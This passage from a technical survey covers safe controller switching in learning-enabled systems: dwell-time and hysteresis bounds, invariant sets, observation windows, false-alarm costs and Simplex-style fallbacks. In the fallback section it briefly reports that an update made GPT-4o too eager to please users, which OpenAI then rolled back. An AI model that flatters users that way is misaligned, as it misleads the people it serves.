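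Long intervals between switches can also be unsafe. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, point out that the active controller may become unacceptably bad before the dwell time allows a switch. In a nonlinear system, the state can reach infinity in a finite time. Under dx/dt = x², a state that starts at 1 does so after one second, so a dwell time of 2.8 seconds would be too long.

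They use hysteresis instead, so a switch can happen at any moment if the evidence for it is strong enough. The rule switches only when a rival dynamics model's error score, multiplied by 1 + h, is no larger than the active one's. Hespanha and Morse had already worked out the average interval that this produces:

τ = ln(1 + h) / (f m)

Here m is the number of candidates, and f is the rate at which the scores discount old errors. So adding candidates or discounting old errors faster weakens the guarantee.

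The driver experiences this as a delay. Suppose the car from the earlier example, with its dry-road and ice dynamics models and the same errors, needs an average interval of 2.8 seconds. With h = 1, a rival can take over only when its score is at most half the active one. For a library of two, f can be as high as 0.125 per second, and the car changes to its ice controller about 9 seconds after reaching the ice. For a library of 21, f can be no higher than about 0.012 per second, and the change takes 96 seconds.

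Running the wrong controller on ice for 96 seconds would be unacceptable. Because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of errors, a designer might reasonably choose faster forgetting and rely on tests, but would then have no proof of stability.

### Switching only inside an invariant set

Safety requires a different rule, based on the state at the moment of the switch. A controller's invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under that controller. If every controller's invariant set lies within the safety limits, the system should switch to a controller only if the current state is in that controller's set.

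Suppose the machine in the two-matrix example breaks if either coordinate exceeds 10 in size. These sets work:

- For controller 1, |x₁| ≤ 10 and |x₂| ≤ 5. The next state is (2x₂, 0), and 2x₂ is at most 10.
- For controller 2, |x₁| ≤ 5 and |x₂| ≤ 10. The next state is (0, 2x₁), and 2x₁ is at most 10.

The rule interrupts the dangerous sequence that starts at (1, 0). The states (0, 2) and (4, 0) lie in both sets, so the rule allows the first switches. At (0, 8), x₂ is too large for controller 1, which would have sent the machine to (16, 0). The rule forbids the switch, so controller 2 keeps running and the next state is (0, 0).

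The proof is that the state starts in some controller's set and remains there after a step under that controller. The system therefore always has at least one permitted controller, and it can switch any number of times within the union of the sets, with no dwell time. The recoverable region of a fallback controller is based on the same idea.

However, the rule doesn't make the system stable. From (0.01, 0), the controllers can alternate for nine steps and push the state out to (0, 5.12), about half its limit, before the rule takes effect. Controller 2 then brings the state to zero, but any small disturbance can start the growth again. The system could repeat this cycle indefinitely without exceeding the limit.

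Disturbances also shrink the sets. If a disturbance can add up to 1 to each coordinate at every step, controller 1 needs |x₂| ≤ 4.5 instead of 5, because 2 × 4.5 + 1 = 10. Engineers call a set that allows for such disturbances a robust invariant set.

### Invariant sets for neural networks

The invariant set is hard to find for a trained network. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang and colleagues (2020) divide the state space into boxes and approximate the network in each box with a polynomial whose error has a known limit. They then treat that error as an extra disturbance and use a standard optimization method to compute a robust invariant set. The computed set is somewhat smaller than the true one, so it is conservative.

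On one network, a closer polynomial fit gave a larger invariant set. A single polynomial of degree 3 had an error of up to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the method found no invariant set. Degree 7 lowered the error to 0.163 and gave a small set after 41 hours of computing. Three polynomials of degree 3, one per box, had an error of 0.102 and gave a larger set in two hours.

A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses among the controllers at every step. Its reward includes a penalty for control effort and a large penalty for choosing a controller whose set doesn't contain the current state. If the network still chooses such a controller, a guard replaces it with a permitted one picked at random.

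Wang and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. One was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test equation, with two neural-network controllers. The other was one car following another, with one neural-network controller and one conventional controller. They ran each method from the same 500 starting states, drawn from the union of the two sets.

| | Learned switching with guard | Controller 1 only | Controller 2 only | Random switching |
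|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator: safe runs | 100% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 92% |
| Oscillator: control effort | 127.8 | 130.1 | 164.1 | 383.8 |
| Car following: safe runs | 100% | 97.4% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Car following: control effort | 835.7 | 854.8 | 997.5 | 1,085.5 |

The safety result is good evidence for the rule, although the comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit. Some runs started a single controller outside its own invariant set, where its safety was not guaranteed. The learned choice of controller also contributed a lot, since over 99.6% of the oscillator runs stayed safe even without the guard. The energy savings were only about 2% compared with whichever single controller used less energy in each system.

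Random switching on the oscillator took about three times the effort of controller 1, even though 92% of its runs were safe. Frequent changes between two competent controllers seem to waste a lot of energy even when they don't cause a failure. A test of random switching with the guard would have shown how much the learned rule adds when the guard handles safety.

Both test systems have only two state variables. Wang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to high-dimensional systems, because both the polynomial fit and the set become much harder to compute. They tested nothing nearly as complex as a legged robot or a controller that works from camera images.

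### Switching while a controller is still learning

The average dwell-time condition assumes that each controller stays the same between switches. Some designs break this assumption, including Narendra and Balakrishnan's, which tunes while it switches. Eslami and Yu's *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyzes the drawbacks of letting controllers change between switches, in systems where an AI agent may adjust a controller's settings, change controllers or call on outside software while the machine is running.

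Their condition is

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

Here ν is the largest jump in energy at a switch, and γ is the rate at which the energy falls while the settings stay fixed. The speed of adaptation is ρ, and L measures how strongly a change of settings can push the energy up. Without adaptation, ρ is zero and the formula is the earlier one in different letters. As ρ grows, the denominator shrinks, so faster adaptation requires slower switching. Once Lρ reaches γ, the theorem no longer guarantees stability, however slow the switching.

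In one of their simulations, ν is 2.2, γ is 0.609 and L is 0.8, which gives these thresholds:

| Adaptation speed ρ | Average interval must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.15 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3.8 seconds |
| 0.7 | 16 seconds |
| 0.8 | No interval is long enough |

Delay has a similar effect. A total delay of d seconds in sensing, computing and deciding subtracts βd from γ. With their value of 2.5 for β, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the threshold from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds, even if nothing adapts. This generalizes the one-step delay in the two-matrix example, and it matters for any switching rule that requires running a large, slow model first.

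Eslami and Yu also show how hysteresis can enforce the interval when the system chooses between two controllers. The system switches to one controller when a score rises past +h and to the other when it falls past −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, crossing that band takes at least 2h/M seconds, so switches are at least that far apart. To guarantee 3.8 seconds between switches with a score that changes by up to 1 per second, h must be at least 1.9.

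The theorem is a modest extension of the older proof. The simulations are less convincing. The fully coupled tests compare one case well inside the stable range with one far outside it (a margin of +0.217 against −4.662), so they provide little evidence about the boundary. For switching alone, the observed boundary is given as near 1.2 seconds in the text but near 1.35 in a caption. If the caption is right, some systems met the 1.3-second condition and still diverged. Eslami and Yu estimated the constants from the matrices' eigenvalues instead of computing them from a checked energy measure, so a small mismatch would not be surprising. They acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify when the decision-maker is a large language model.

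### Replacing a neural controller when the state is small

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) instead sets no limit on how often the system may update its neural controller, provided that the machine is close enough to its target at each update. How close it must be depends on how strongly the new controller reacts.

They measure reactions by gain, the largest factor by which a component can amplify the overall size of its input. Let G be the gain of the machine, K the gain of the new controller, and |x| the distance from the target. The system may make its i-th update if

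G (K + 1) |x| ≤ rᵢ

where the numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, … are a budget that the designer sets in advance. The left-hand side limits how much motion the leftover error |x| can cause under the new controller. If the squares of the budget have a finite sum, then all the updates together add only a finite amount of motion, and it dies away as long as the disturbances do too. If the designer only wants the state to stay bounded, the budget can remain constant.

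Suppose G is 2 and the current budget is 1. At a distance of 0.1 from the target, the system can install a controller with a gain of up to 4. At 0.25 the limit is 1, and at 0.5 or more no update is possible. The condition leads to two schemes:

- The scheduled scheme tries an update at fixed times, measures the distance, and trains a new controller within the gain that the condition allows. If no gain is low enough, the old controller stays.
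- The triggered scheme fixes the highest gain in advance and waits until the state is close enough to the target.

In both schemes the new controller starts with an empty memory and receives the current state as its first input. Stability doesn't depend on how good the new controller is, so training can stop early if time runs out.

In the first test, two simulated robots passed through a narrow gap while the system tried to update the controller every tenth of a second. Over 50 runs, the average penalty, which combined distance from the target, effort and closeness to obstacles, was 35.1% lower than with a fixed controller trained beforehand. It was 40.3% lower when the robots received two sudden shocks. In a second test, with moving obstacles, the updated controller also had a lower penalty than a planner that recomputed a fixed sequence of actions at every step.

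A system with a library of controllers usually switches because its present controller is doing badly, and by then the machine may be far from its target. In those states, the condition allows only a very gentle replacement, or none. The method therefore looks better suited to regularly improving a controller that already works than to replacing one that is failing.

### When the environment no longer matches the proof

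Each of these guarantees depends on an accurate description of the machine and its surroundings, but systems often switch controllers because that description has just become wrong.

| Condition for switching | Guarantee | What it assumes about the dynamics | A change that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dwell time (Hespanha and Morse) | Stability | Every controller is stable and settles at the same point, with known λ and μ | A controller settles more slowly or becomes unstable |
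| Invariant sets (Wang and colleagues) | Safety | The dynamics are a known polynomial, and disturbances stay within a limit | The machine reacts more strongly, or disturbances exceed the limit |
| Slower switching during adaptation (Eslami and Yu) | Stability | Every controller is stable at all permitted settings, with known bounds on decay and on the effect of adaptation | Decay weakens, or delays grow |
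| Updates near the target (Saccani and colleagues) | Stability | The machine is stable, or a basic controller makes it so, and its dynamics model is exact | The dynamics model is wrong, or the basic controller stops working |

The two-matrix example shows how a change can destroy one guarantee and leave another intact. Suppose the surface becomes slippery, and each controller now triples a coordinate instead of doubling it. Either controller alone still reaches zero in two steps, so both remain stable, but the stored invariant sets are now wrong. The stored set for controller 1 contains the state (0, 4), so the rule would approve switching to controller 1 there. That switch would break the machine, because controller 1 now sends it to (12, 0), past its limit of 10.

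The dwell-time condition fails more gradually. If λ drops from 0.5 to 0.3 per second, the required average interval rises from 2.8 to 4.6 seconds, and a system that switches every 4 seconds loses its guarantee without any visible sign. If a controller becomes unstable in the new conditions, V grows while it is active, and a dwell time does harm by keeping that controller active. A practical rule should therefore end the dwell time early when the state approaches a safety limit.

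Two controllers may lack a common resting point even in the old environment. For example, one heating controller may aim for 19 °C and another for 21 °C, or one car controller may hold a cruising speed while another brings the car to a halt. The theorem as Hespanha and Morse state it doesn't apply to such pairs. Invariant sets don't require a common resting point, so they are the more natural tool for switching to a controller with a different target.

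Saccani and colleagues leave errors in the dynamics model to future work. Their controller calculates the disturbance from the prediction error, so it has the same weakness as Nakamura and colleagues' replay when the dynamics change. The controller then reacts partly to its own actions, which the proof assumes does not happen. They tested the controller with two outside pushes and did not change the dynamics.

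Wang and colleagues tested disturbances larger than their computed sets allowed for. Every run stayed safe at twice the limit, and 99.2% of the oscillator runs and 99.6% of the car runs stayed safe at four times the limit. The sets evidently had some safety margin. But the researchers didn't test a change in how the machine responds to its controller, which is a harder test than larger disturbances.

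Designers can add margin by computing the sets for a range of dynamics. In the two-matrix example, making the set valid for any factor up to 3 tightens the bound for controller 1 from |x₂| ≤ 5 to |x₂| ≤ 3.3. The rule then blocks some harmless switches under ordinary conditions, and it still fails at a factor of 4.

An easier precaution is to check the assumption while the system runs. The invariant sets assume an explicit limit on disturbances, and if a prediction error exceeds that limit, the stored sets' guarantees no longer hold. The check can come too late, since the first large error may occur at the very step that takes the machine past its safety limit.

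## How long to observe the chosen controller

After a switch, the system observes the new controller for a while before deciding whether to keep it. This wait lets the disturbance from the switch die away and gives the system time to collect enough evidence to tell a good controller from a bad one. REPTILE's three steps left little time for either.

### Letting the disturbance die away

A new controller starts in the state the old one left. If a car is already sliding when its ice controller takes over, the first second of driving is weak evidence of how good that controller is.

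Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, calculate a minimum window for this purpose. They assume that at least one controller in the library satisfies

|xₜ| ≤ κρᵗ|x₀| + βw

Here |x₀| is the distance from the target at the switch, |xₜ| is the distance t steps later, and w is the largest possible disturbance. The number ρ, which is below 1, sets how quickly the effect of the starting distance fades. The factor κ allows for a temporary increase, and β measures how strongly disturbances push the machine away. The window must last at least

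τ = ln(2√2 κ) / (−ln ρ)

steps, after which no more than 35% of the starting distance remains. With κ = 3, that takes 21 steps if ρ is 0.9 and 213 steps if ρ is 0.99. One window for a whole library therefore has to suit the slowest controller that the designers would still call good.

Some good controllers slow down as they near the target, so no fixed ρ describes them. For example, if the remaining distance after t steps is 1/(1 + t) of the original, the first 90% is covered in 9 steps, but 99.9% takes 999. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate*, handle such controllers by making each window at least as long as the one before, without an upper limit. The disturbances from switching then take up a shrinking share of the operating time. They prove that the system eventually becomes as stable as if the library contained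 no destabilizing controllers. However, a system with very long windows reacts slowly to a mediocre controller that is not bad enough to trigger an early stop.

### How many observations are enough

Suppose the system scores each observation between 0 and 1 and keeps a controller if its average reaches a pass mark. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that luck decides the result. For n independent observations, the probability that the average exceeds its true value by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). To keep this probability below δ, the system needs

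n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

observations. If the pass mark is 0.7 and a bad controller's true average is 0.6, the gap Δ is 0.1, and limiting the chance of accepting it to 5% takes 150 observations. If its true average is 0.2, the gap is 0.5, and 6 are enough. Halving the gap quadruples the count, so most of a long window goes into judging controllers that are close to the pass mark.

Successive observations of a machine are not independent, however. A car that is 40 cm off the centre of its lane will still be about 40 cm off a twentieth of a second later, so the second measurement adds almost nothing. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, extended the inequality to sequences in which each state depends on the one before. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives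 a shorter proof. The required number of observations grows by the factor

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the present depends on the past. In the simplest case, the state stays the same with probability λ at each step and otherwise takes a fresh random value.

| λ | Factor | Observations for a gap of 0.1 | Observations for a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 150 | 6 |
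| 0.5 | 3 | 450 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2,846 | 114 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 29,808 | 1,193 |

A smaller factor would not be valid in general, because even a two-state chain needs this one when the gap is small. Measuring more often doesn't shorten the observation time. If the system doubles its sampling rate, λ rises from 0.9 to √0.9, or about 0.95, and the factor rises from 19 to 38. The system then needs twice as many observations, which take the same time to collect as before.

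Designers rarely know λ exactly, but an overestimate keeps the inequality valid. A controller that corrects errors slowly has a higher λ and needs a longer window than one that corrects them quickly.

The inequality assumes that the machine has already settled into its usual pattern under the new controller, which is false just after a switch. Kachaiev notes that if the switch makes some starting states up to C times as likely as they are in settled operation, ln(1/δ) in the formula becomes ln(C/δ). With C = 100, a gap of 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the number of observations needed rises from 2,846 to 7,221. Discarding the early data takes fewer observations. In the simple chain above, after 66 discarded observations the starting state has so little influence that another 2,932 are enough, for a total of 2,998. The system should therefore wait for the effect of the switch to fade before it starts to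 score the controller.

### Sun and Jadbabaie's two tests

Sun and Jadbabaie's procedure for searching a library can evaluate a controller before the machine settles. They divide time into fixed-length episodes, run one controller in each, and apply two tests to the measurements. The controller scores 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

**The instability test** checks whether the machine is running out of control. The system uses the first few measurements to work out the machine's state at the start of the episode. The dynamics model stored with the controller then predicts the last measurement. If the real value is too far from the prediction, the controller fails the test. Because the prediction starts from the inherited state, a competent summer controller would not fail just because the room was already overheated when it took over.

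The episode must be long enough for instability to show. A disturbance that grows by 10% a step takes 49 steps to become a hundred times as large, but one that grows by 1% a step takes 463. Slow instability is less dangerous at first and takes much longer to detect.

**The identification test** rules out controllers that keep the machine stable but were built for different dynamics. Throughout the episode, the system adds a small random signal to the controller's actions and subtracts the response that the stored dynamics model predicts from the measured response. If the model is right, the remainder is mostly noise, so a remainder that still varies with the random signal indicates that the model is wrong. A stronger random signal shortens the test, up to a point, but also shakes the machine more.

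With long enough episodes, the tests have these pass rates:

| Controller | Chance of scoring 1 in an episode |
|---|---|
| Matches the machine | At least 14/15, or 93% |
| Destabilizes the machine | At most 3/5, or 60% |
| Keeps it stable but was built for other dynamics | At most 1/2, or 50% |

A single episode is therefore weak evidence, since a destabilizing controller may pass it more often than not, so the system needs repeated episodes. These rates hold whatever state an episode starts in, so Sun and Jadbabaie can use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that doesn't require the episodes to be independent. The factor (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) does not apply to the number of episodes.

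### How many episodes the search needs

The system first runs each of the N controllers once. It then picks the controller with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus √(a/q), where q is now the number of episodes that controller has run. After L episodes, the system commits to the controller it picked most often.

The proof depends on how quickly the bonus shrinks:

1. With high probability, every average score stays within √(a/q) of the limits in the table.
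2. The matching controller's average plus its bonus is then always at least 14/15.
3. For any other controller, the average plus the bonus is at most 3/5 + 2√(a/q). Once q exceeds 36a, this is less than 14/15, and the system stops picking that controller.
4. With a = L/(72N), each wrong controller runs in at most L/(2N) episodes. All the wrong controllers together therefore run in fewer than half of the episodes, and the matching controller runs in the rest.

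Running L = 72N ln(72N²/δ) episodes is enough for this to work with probability 1 − δ, so the number of episodes grows as N log N. The length of each episode grows as log N, because a larger library creates more chances for an identification error. Multiplying the two gives the bound of N log² N steps.

The formula's constants are so large that, for 21 controllers and an error of 5%, it gives about 20,200 episodes, which would take more than an hour even at 0.2 seconds each. An actual search would probably finish much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are linear and that one of the stored dynamics models matches the machine exactly, so it doesn't cover a library of neural-network controllers on a road that none of the dynamics models describes.

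Sun and Jadbabaie's procedure looks for the one matching controller, even when its neighbour in the library would perform almost as well. Many systems need only an adequate controller and could stop searching earlier.

Li and colleagues tested that trade-off on a simulated drone with 81 candidate controllers, averaging over 100 runs. One method kept the first controller it found to be stable, while theirs continued to compare the costs of the stable ones. The simpler method did better at the start because it experimented less, but its extra cost compared with the best controller grew steadily. With their method, the drone flew farther from the target at first and closer to it later. If conditions change every few minutes, the simpler method may well be the better choice.

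### The cost of trying destabilizing controllers

Every trial of a destabilizing controller leaves the machine further from its target, and the next trial starts from there. If the distance triples before the system ends each trial, five trials in a row multiply it by 243 and ten multiply it by 59,049.

The guarantees reflect this growth. Li and colleagues' bound contains a term that is exponential in the number of destabilizing controllers. Sun and Jadbabaie's bound allows the early disturbance to grow as exp(O(N log(N/δ))), where N is the size of the whole library. The extra logarithm appears because their system measures only some of the machine's variables and may have to try a destabilizing controller several times before it can be identified from the scores. Their bound assumes the worst case, in which all the destabilizing trials are consecutive. This is unlikely because the selection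 formula increasingly favours the matching controller, though their earlier method did run destabilizing controllers consecutively.

A system that knows nothing about a controller except what happens when it runs must run each bad controller at least once to find out that it is bad. Chen and Hazan (2020) prove a related limit in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*. For any control method that starts without knowledge of the dynamics, there is a linear dynamical system on which the start-up cost is exponential in the system's size, even without disturbances. The state can grow exponentially before the method has learned enough to control it.

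Sun and Jadbabaie cite this result to argue that losses from exploration are unavoidable. The result only partly supports them, because Chen and Hazan's exponent depends on the size of the machine, not the number of stored controllers, and their method has no controller library. A system with stored dynamics models can avoid some trials by checking every model against the same measurements, as estimator-based supervision does. Sun and Jadbabaie test only the active controller's dynamics model and suggest checking all the stored models as future work.

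### Ending a trial early

The system can limit the damage by ending a trial as soon as the machine crosses a danger threshold. Li and colleagues check their inequality for the distance |xₜ| at every step. If |xₜ| exceeds the limit, the system permanently drops the controller and picks another.

Suppose κ is 3, ρ is 0.9, βw is 1 and the machine starts at a distance of 10. The limit is then 30 × 0.9ᵗ + 1, which falls from 28 after one step to about 4.3 after 21 steps.

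- A controller that increases the distance by 20% a step crosses the limit at step 4, at a distance of 20.7. Without early stopping, the distance would reach 460 by the end of the 21-step window.
- A controller that merely holds the machine at a distance of 10 crosses the limit at step 12.

A controller that satisfies the inequality never crosses the limit, provided that disturbances stay within w. The check is therefore unusually safe to repeat, but it relies on the designers choosing the constants well. If the constants are too strict, the system may drop every controller. Li and colleagues suggest loosening them and starting again, or giving up once the constants pass a set maximum. Dropping a controller permanently makes sense only while conditions stay the same.

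Sun and Jadbabaie used early stopping in their simulation, but their theorem doesn't cover it. They simulated the machine with an unknown gain between 1 and 40, using Anderson and colleagues' library of 21 controllers. The true gain was the highest in the library, the search began with the controller for the lowest, and the machine started far from its target. Each episode lasted at most 0.2 seconds (200 steps), and the system switched controllers as soon as the instability test crossed its threshold. The machine strayed less from its target than it did under an estimator-based supervisor with a dwell time of 0.2 seconds.

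They attribute this result mainly to early stopping, which the estimator-based supervisor lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that their selection formula is better. A fairer test would give both methods the same early stopping rule and cover more than this one scenario, for which they had tuned both methods' settings.

Each extra check of a random measurement is another chance to reject a good controller by accident. In Sun and Jadbabaie's theorem, the instability test compares only the last measurement of an episode with the threshold. Adding up the error probabilities shows that, with 200 checks instead of one, raising the threshold by about half would preserve the guarantee for a machine with one output. An unstable machine would still cross the higher threshold soon.

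Without such a correction, false alarms accumulate. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 20 connections in 151 overlapping windows. Each check used a strict threshold of about 1%, yet 90% of runs with no change produced a false alarm. Raising the threshold and requiring more alarms in a row cut this to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes.

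Sequential tests build in this correction, and they can also end a trial early once the evidence is clear. Netflix uses one for canary tests, in which a new version of its software runs on a small scale before full release. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), engineers can monitor the new version continuously and stop at any moment without exceeding the chosen false-alarm rate. In robotics, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) fixes the false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials, then looks for the stopping rule that minimizes the expected number of trials plus a penalty for missing a real difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 25% to 35% in comparisons of robot policies. The robots in such comparisons make separate attempts at a task,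 so a designer who applies these tests to one continuous run must still allow for dependence between successive measurements.

### Hysteresis and the number of switches

Once the window ends, the system can keep switching between two controllers with similar scores. The margin h in Hespanha and colleagues' hysteresis rule prevents this. It is a percentage, so it works the same whatever units the errors are in.

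The rule limits the total number of switches because a controller can return only after its score has grown. When the system leaves a controller, that controller's score is 1 + h times the lowest one. To be picked again, it must itself have the lowest score, and if scores never fall, the lowest score must by then have risen by a factor of at least 1 + h. For m candidates, the number of switches is at most

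1 + m + m ln(R) / ln(1 + h)

where R is the final score of any chosen candidate divided by the lowest score at the start. With 21 candidates and R = 100, a margin of 10% allows up to 1,036 switches and a margin of 100% allows up to 161. If one dynamics model fits so well that its total error stays bounded, R stays bounded too, and the switching eventually stops.

Hysteresis lets the system leave a failing controller immediately, but a fixed window protects better against a short burst of misleading data. The textbook *Adaptive Control* mentions combining the two. Eslami and Yu also allow the hysteresis margin to vary with the machine's state, so it can be wider where the scores change quickly.

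### Waiting before a switch

A delay before a switch, unlike the window after it, is meant to filter out brief disturbances, such as one patch of wet leaves, that would be over before a new controller could help. The old controller keeps running during this delay, so a longer delay means more time with a controller that may be failing. AdaMLS's quarter-second pause is one such delay.

Mobile phones combine such a delay with hysteresis when they move between transmitters. *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the standard rule. When another transmitter's signal is stronger by a set margin, the phone starts a timer, and it requests the switch only if the signal stays that much stronger until the timer runs out. Small margins and short timers cause "ping-pongs", in which the phone quickly returns to its old transmitter,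 for instance within a second. With large margins and long timers, the phone may lose its connection before it switches.

*Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (2025) measured how often this happens when American networks move phones onto 5G. Ping-pongs made up 18% of these switches at AT&T, which used very short timers, and 10% at T-Mobile. Timer length seemed to matter much more than margin size. But Verizon mostly used longer timers than T-Mobile and still had almost as many ping-pongs as AT&T, because its 5G signal was weak, which a longer timer cannot fix.

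A short delay can filter out many hospital monitor alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews a study in which a 14-second delay in intensive care halved the false alarms and a 19-second delay cut all alarms by 67%. In emergency treatment of injured patients, where there is less time to wait, a 5-second delay would have removed 49% of all alarms. The 67% and 49% reductions may include real alarms, so these figures don't show that the delays were harmless.

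The delay can also be measured in readings. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a system that raises an alarm only when the predicted risk stays above a threshold for several events in a row. Dependence between readings weakens this filter too. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of being falsely high, three in a row are falsely high 0.1% of the time. In the simple chain with λ = 0.9, the figure is 8.3%.

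### When one mistake costs more than the other

At the end of the window, the system can mistakenly reject a good controller or keep a bad one. These mistakes are rarely equally serious. Rejecting a good controller may waste an hour on training a replacement, while keeping a bad one may wreck the machine.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, work out how many false alarms a system can afford. They studied simulated robot arms whose learned policies follow written instructions, with a monitor that can stop an attempt and start again. Stopping pays off if the false-alarm rate is below

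f* = p/(1 − p) × (share of failures caught × saving per failure caught) / (cost of a needless stop)

where p is the share of attempts that fail. Suppose 10% fail, the monitor catches all of them, each early stop saves 0.3 times the cost of a reset, and a needless stop costs 1.2 times as much as a reset. The limit is then 0.111 × 0.3/1.2, or 2.8%. In their own tests, even a perfect detector that recognized every failure at the start could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor, set to a nominal rate of 5%, made the average task more expensive than never intervening.

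The limit was this low because most attempts succeeded and the failed ones wasted only time, since they all ended by timing out. If catching a failure prevented six times the loss caused by a reset, for example by avoiding a collision, the limit in the example above would rise to 56%.

The value of an alarm also depends on what the system can do next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved moments from 66 failed attempts by one policy and tried to continue from them. In 14 attempts, the policy itself still had a reasonable chance of success from at least one of these moments. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised the number to 34, although the script made matters worse in other tests.

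Once the designers have chosen a limit for each mistake, Hoeffding's inequality gives both the window and the pass mark. Let D be the difference between a good controller's average score and a bad one's, let δ₁ be the allowed chance of keeping a bad controller, and let δ₂ be the allowed chance of rejecting a good one. The number of independent observations needed is

n = (√ln(1/δ₁) + √ln(1/δ₂))² / (2D²)

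and the pass mark divides D in the same proportion as the two square roots. Suppose good controllers average 0.8 and bad ones 0.4.

| Chance of keeping a bad controller | Chance of rejecting a good one | Observations | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 38 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 54 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 87 | 0.60 |

Allowing more needless rejections shortens the window from 87 observations to 54, with the same protection against bad controllers. With λ = 0.9, the window shortens from 1,641 observations to 1,021.

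A longer window also has a cost of its own, because a bad controller stays in charge until it ends. Suppose that each step under a bad controller costs c and that keeping it after the window costs B. With a gap of Δ between its true average and the pass mark, the total expected cost is lowest at about

n = ln(2Δ²B/c) / (2Δ²)

For a gap of 0.2, the best window is 55 observations if B is 1,000 times c and 112 if B is 100,000 times c. Making the final mistake a hundred times as harmful only about doubles the window. If a bad controller is equally dangerous during the window and after it, B and c rise together and the best window stays the same. In that case, a stricter threshold for early stopping gives more protection than a longer window.

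## The safe fallback

A system can reject every controller in its library, and a controller can start to fail long before its observation window ends. In either case, a fallback controller, which designers choose for safety more than performance, has to take over immediately. It may run for a second, until a brief problem passes, or for as long as it takes to train a replacement.

### Four kinds of fallback

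Engineers use the word for four different arrangements.

| Fallback | Reason to trust it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A simple verified controller | Engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe from a known set of states | The machine is outside that set, or its dynamics have changed since the proof |
| The last version known to work | It has a record of successful use | The environment has changed, so the old record no longer applies |
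| The best controller in the library | It scored higher than the others | None of them is good enough |
| Restricted operation or a stop | It avoids the conditions that cause trouble | The trouble also occurs elsewhere, or stopping is dangerous |

REPTILE relied on the best controller in its library, so a controller that had just failed its check ran the room for another hour.

Software companies often go back to the last version that worked, because the new version usually caused the trouble. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's report, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April and realized over the weekend that the model had become too eager to please users. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring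 the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This worked because the update had caused the problem, and the people using ChatGPT were much the same as the week before. Going back to last week's driving controller would not help when a road freezes, because it handles ice no better than this week's.

Restricted operation keeps the learned controller but avoids the conditions it handles badly. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Such a restriction assumes the fault matters only on freeways. If the cars misread road closures in general, the same fault could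 appear at roadworks on city streets, though at lower speeds.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design with a verified controller as its fallback. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades* (1998). They wanted to let engineers install a new controller on a running machine without endangering the machine if the controller was bad. Engineers have since used the design for learned controllers.

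A decision module chooses between the unverified controller and the simpler, verified one. It has to hand over control while the fallback can still prevent an accident. A moving machine needs time to stop or turn, so switching when it is about to enter a forbidden state would be too late.

The states in which the fallback can still do this make up its recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the fallback's largest invariant set that contains no unsafe state. The safety argument is short:

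1. The machine starts inside the recoverable region.
2. Before each step, the decision module checks where the learned controller's proposed action would take the machine. If the next state is inside the region, the action goes ahead.
3. If the next state is outside, the fallback acts instead, and its action keeps the machine inside the region.

The machine therefore never leaves the region, however badly the learned controller behaves. The design suits neural networks because the proof relies only on assumptions about the fallback, the decision module and the dynamics.

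Step 2 requires a prediction. If the dynamics are fully known, the module can simulate one step. If they are uncertain, it can compute every state that the machine might reach in one step and check whether any is outside the region. Another method takes less computation: shrink the region in advance by the greatest distance the machine can move in one step, and hand over control as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region. This needs no prediction while the machine runs, but it triggers some unnecessary hand-overs.

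### When a rover hands over control

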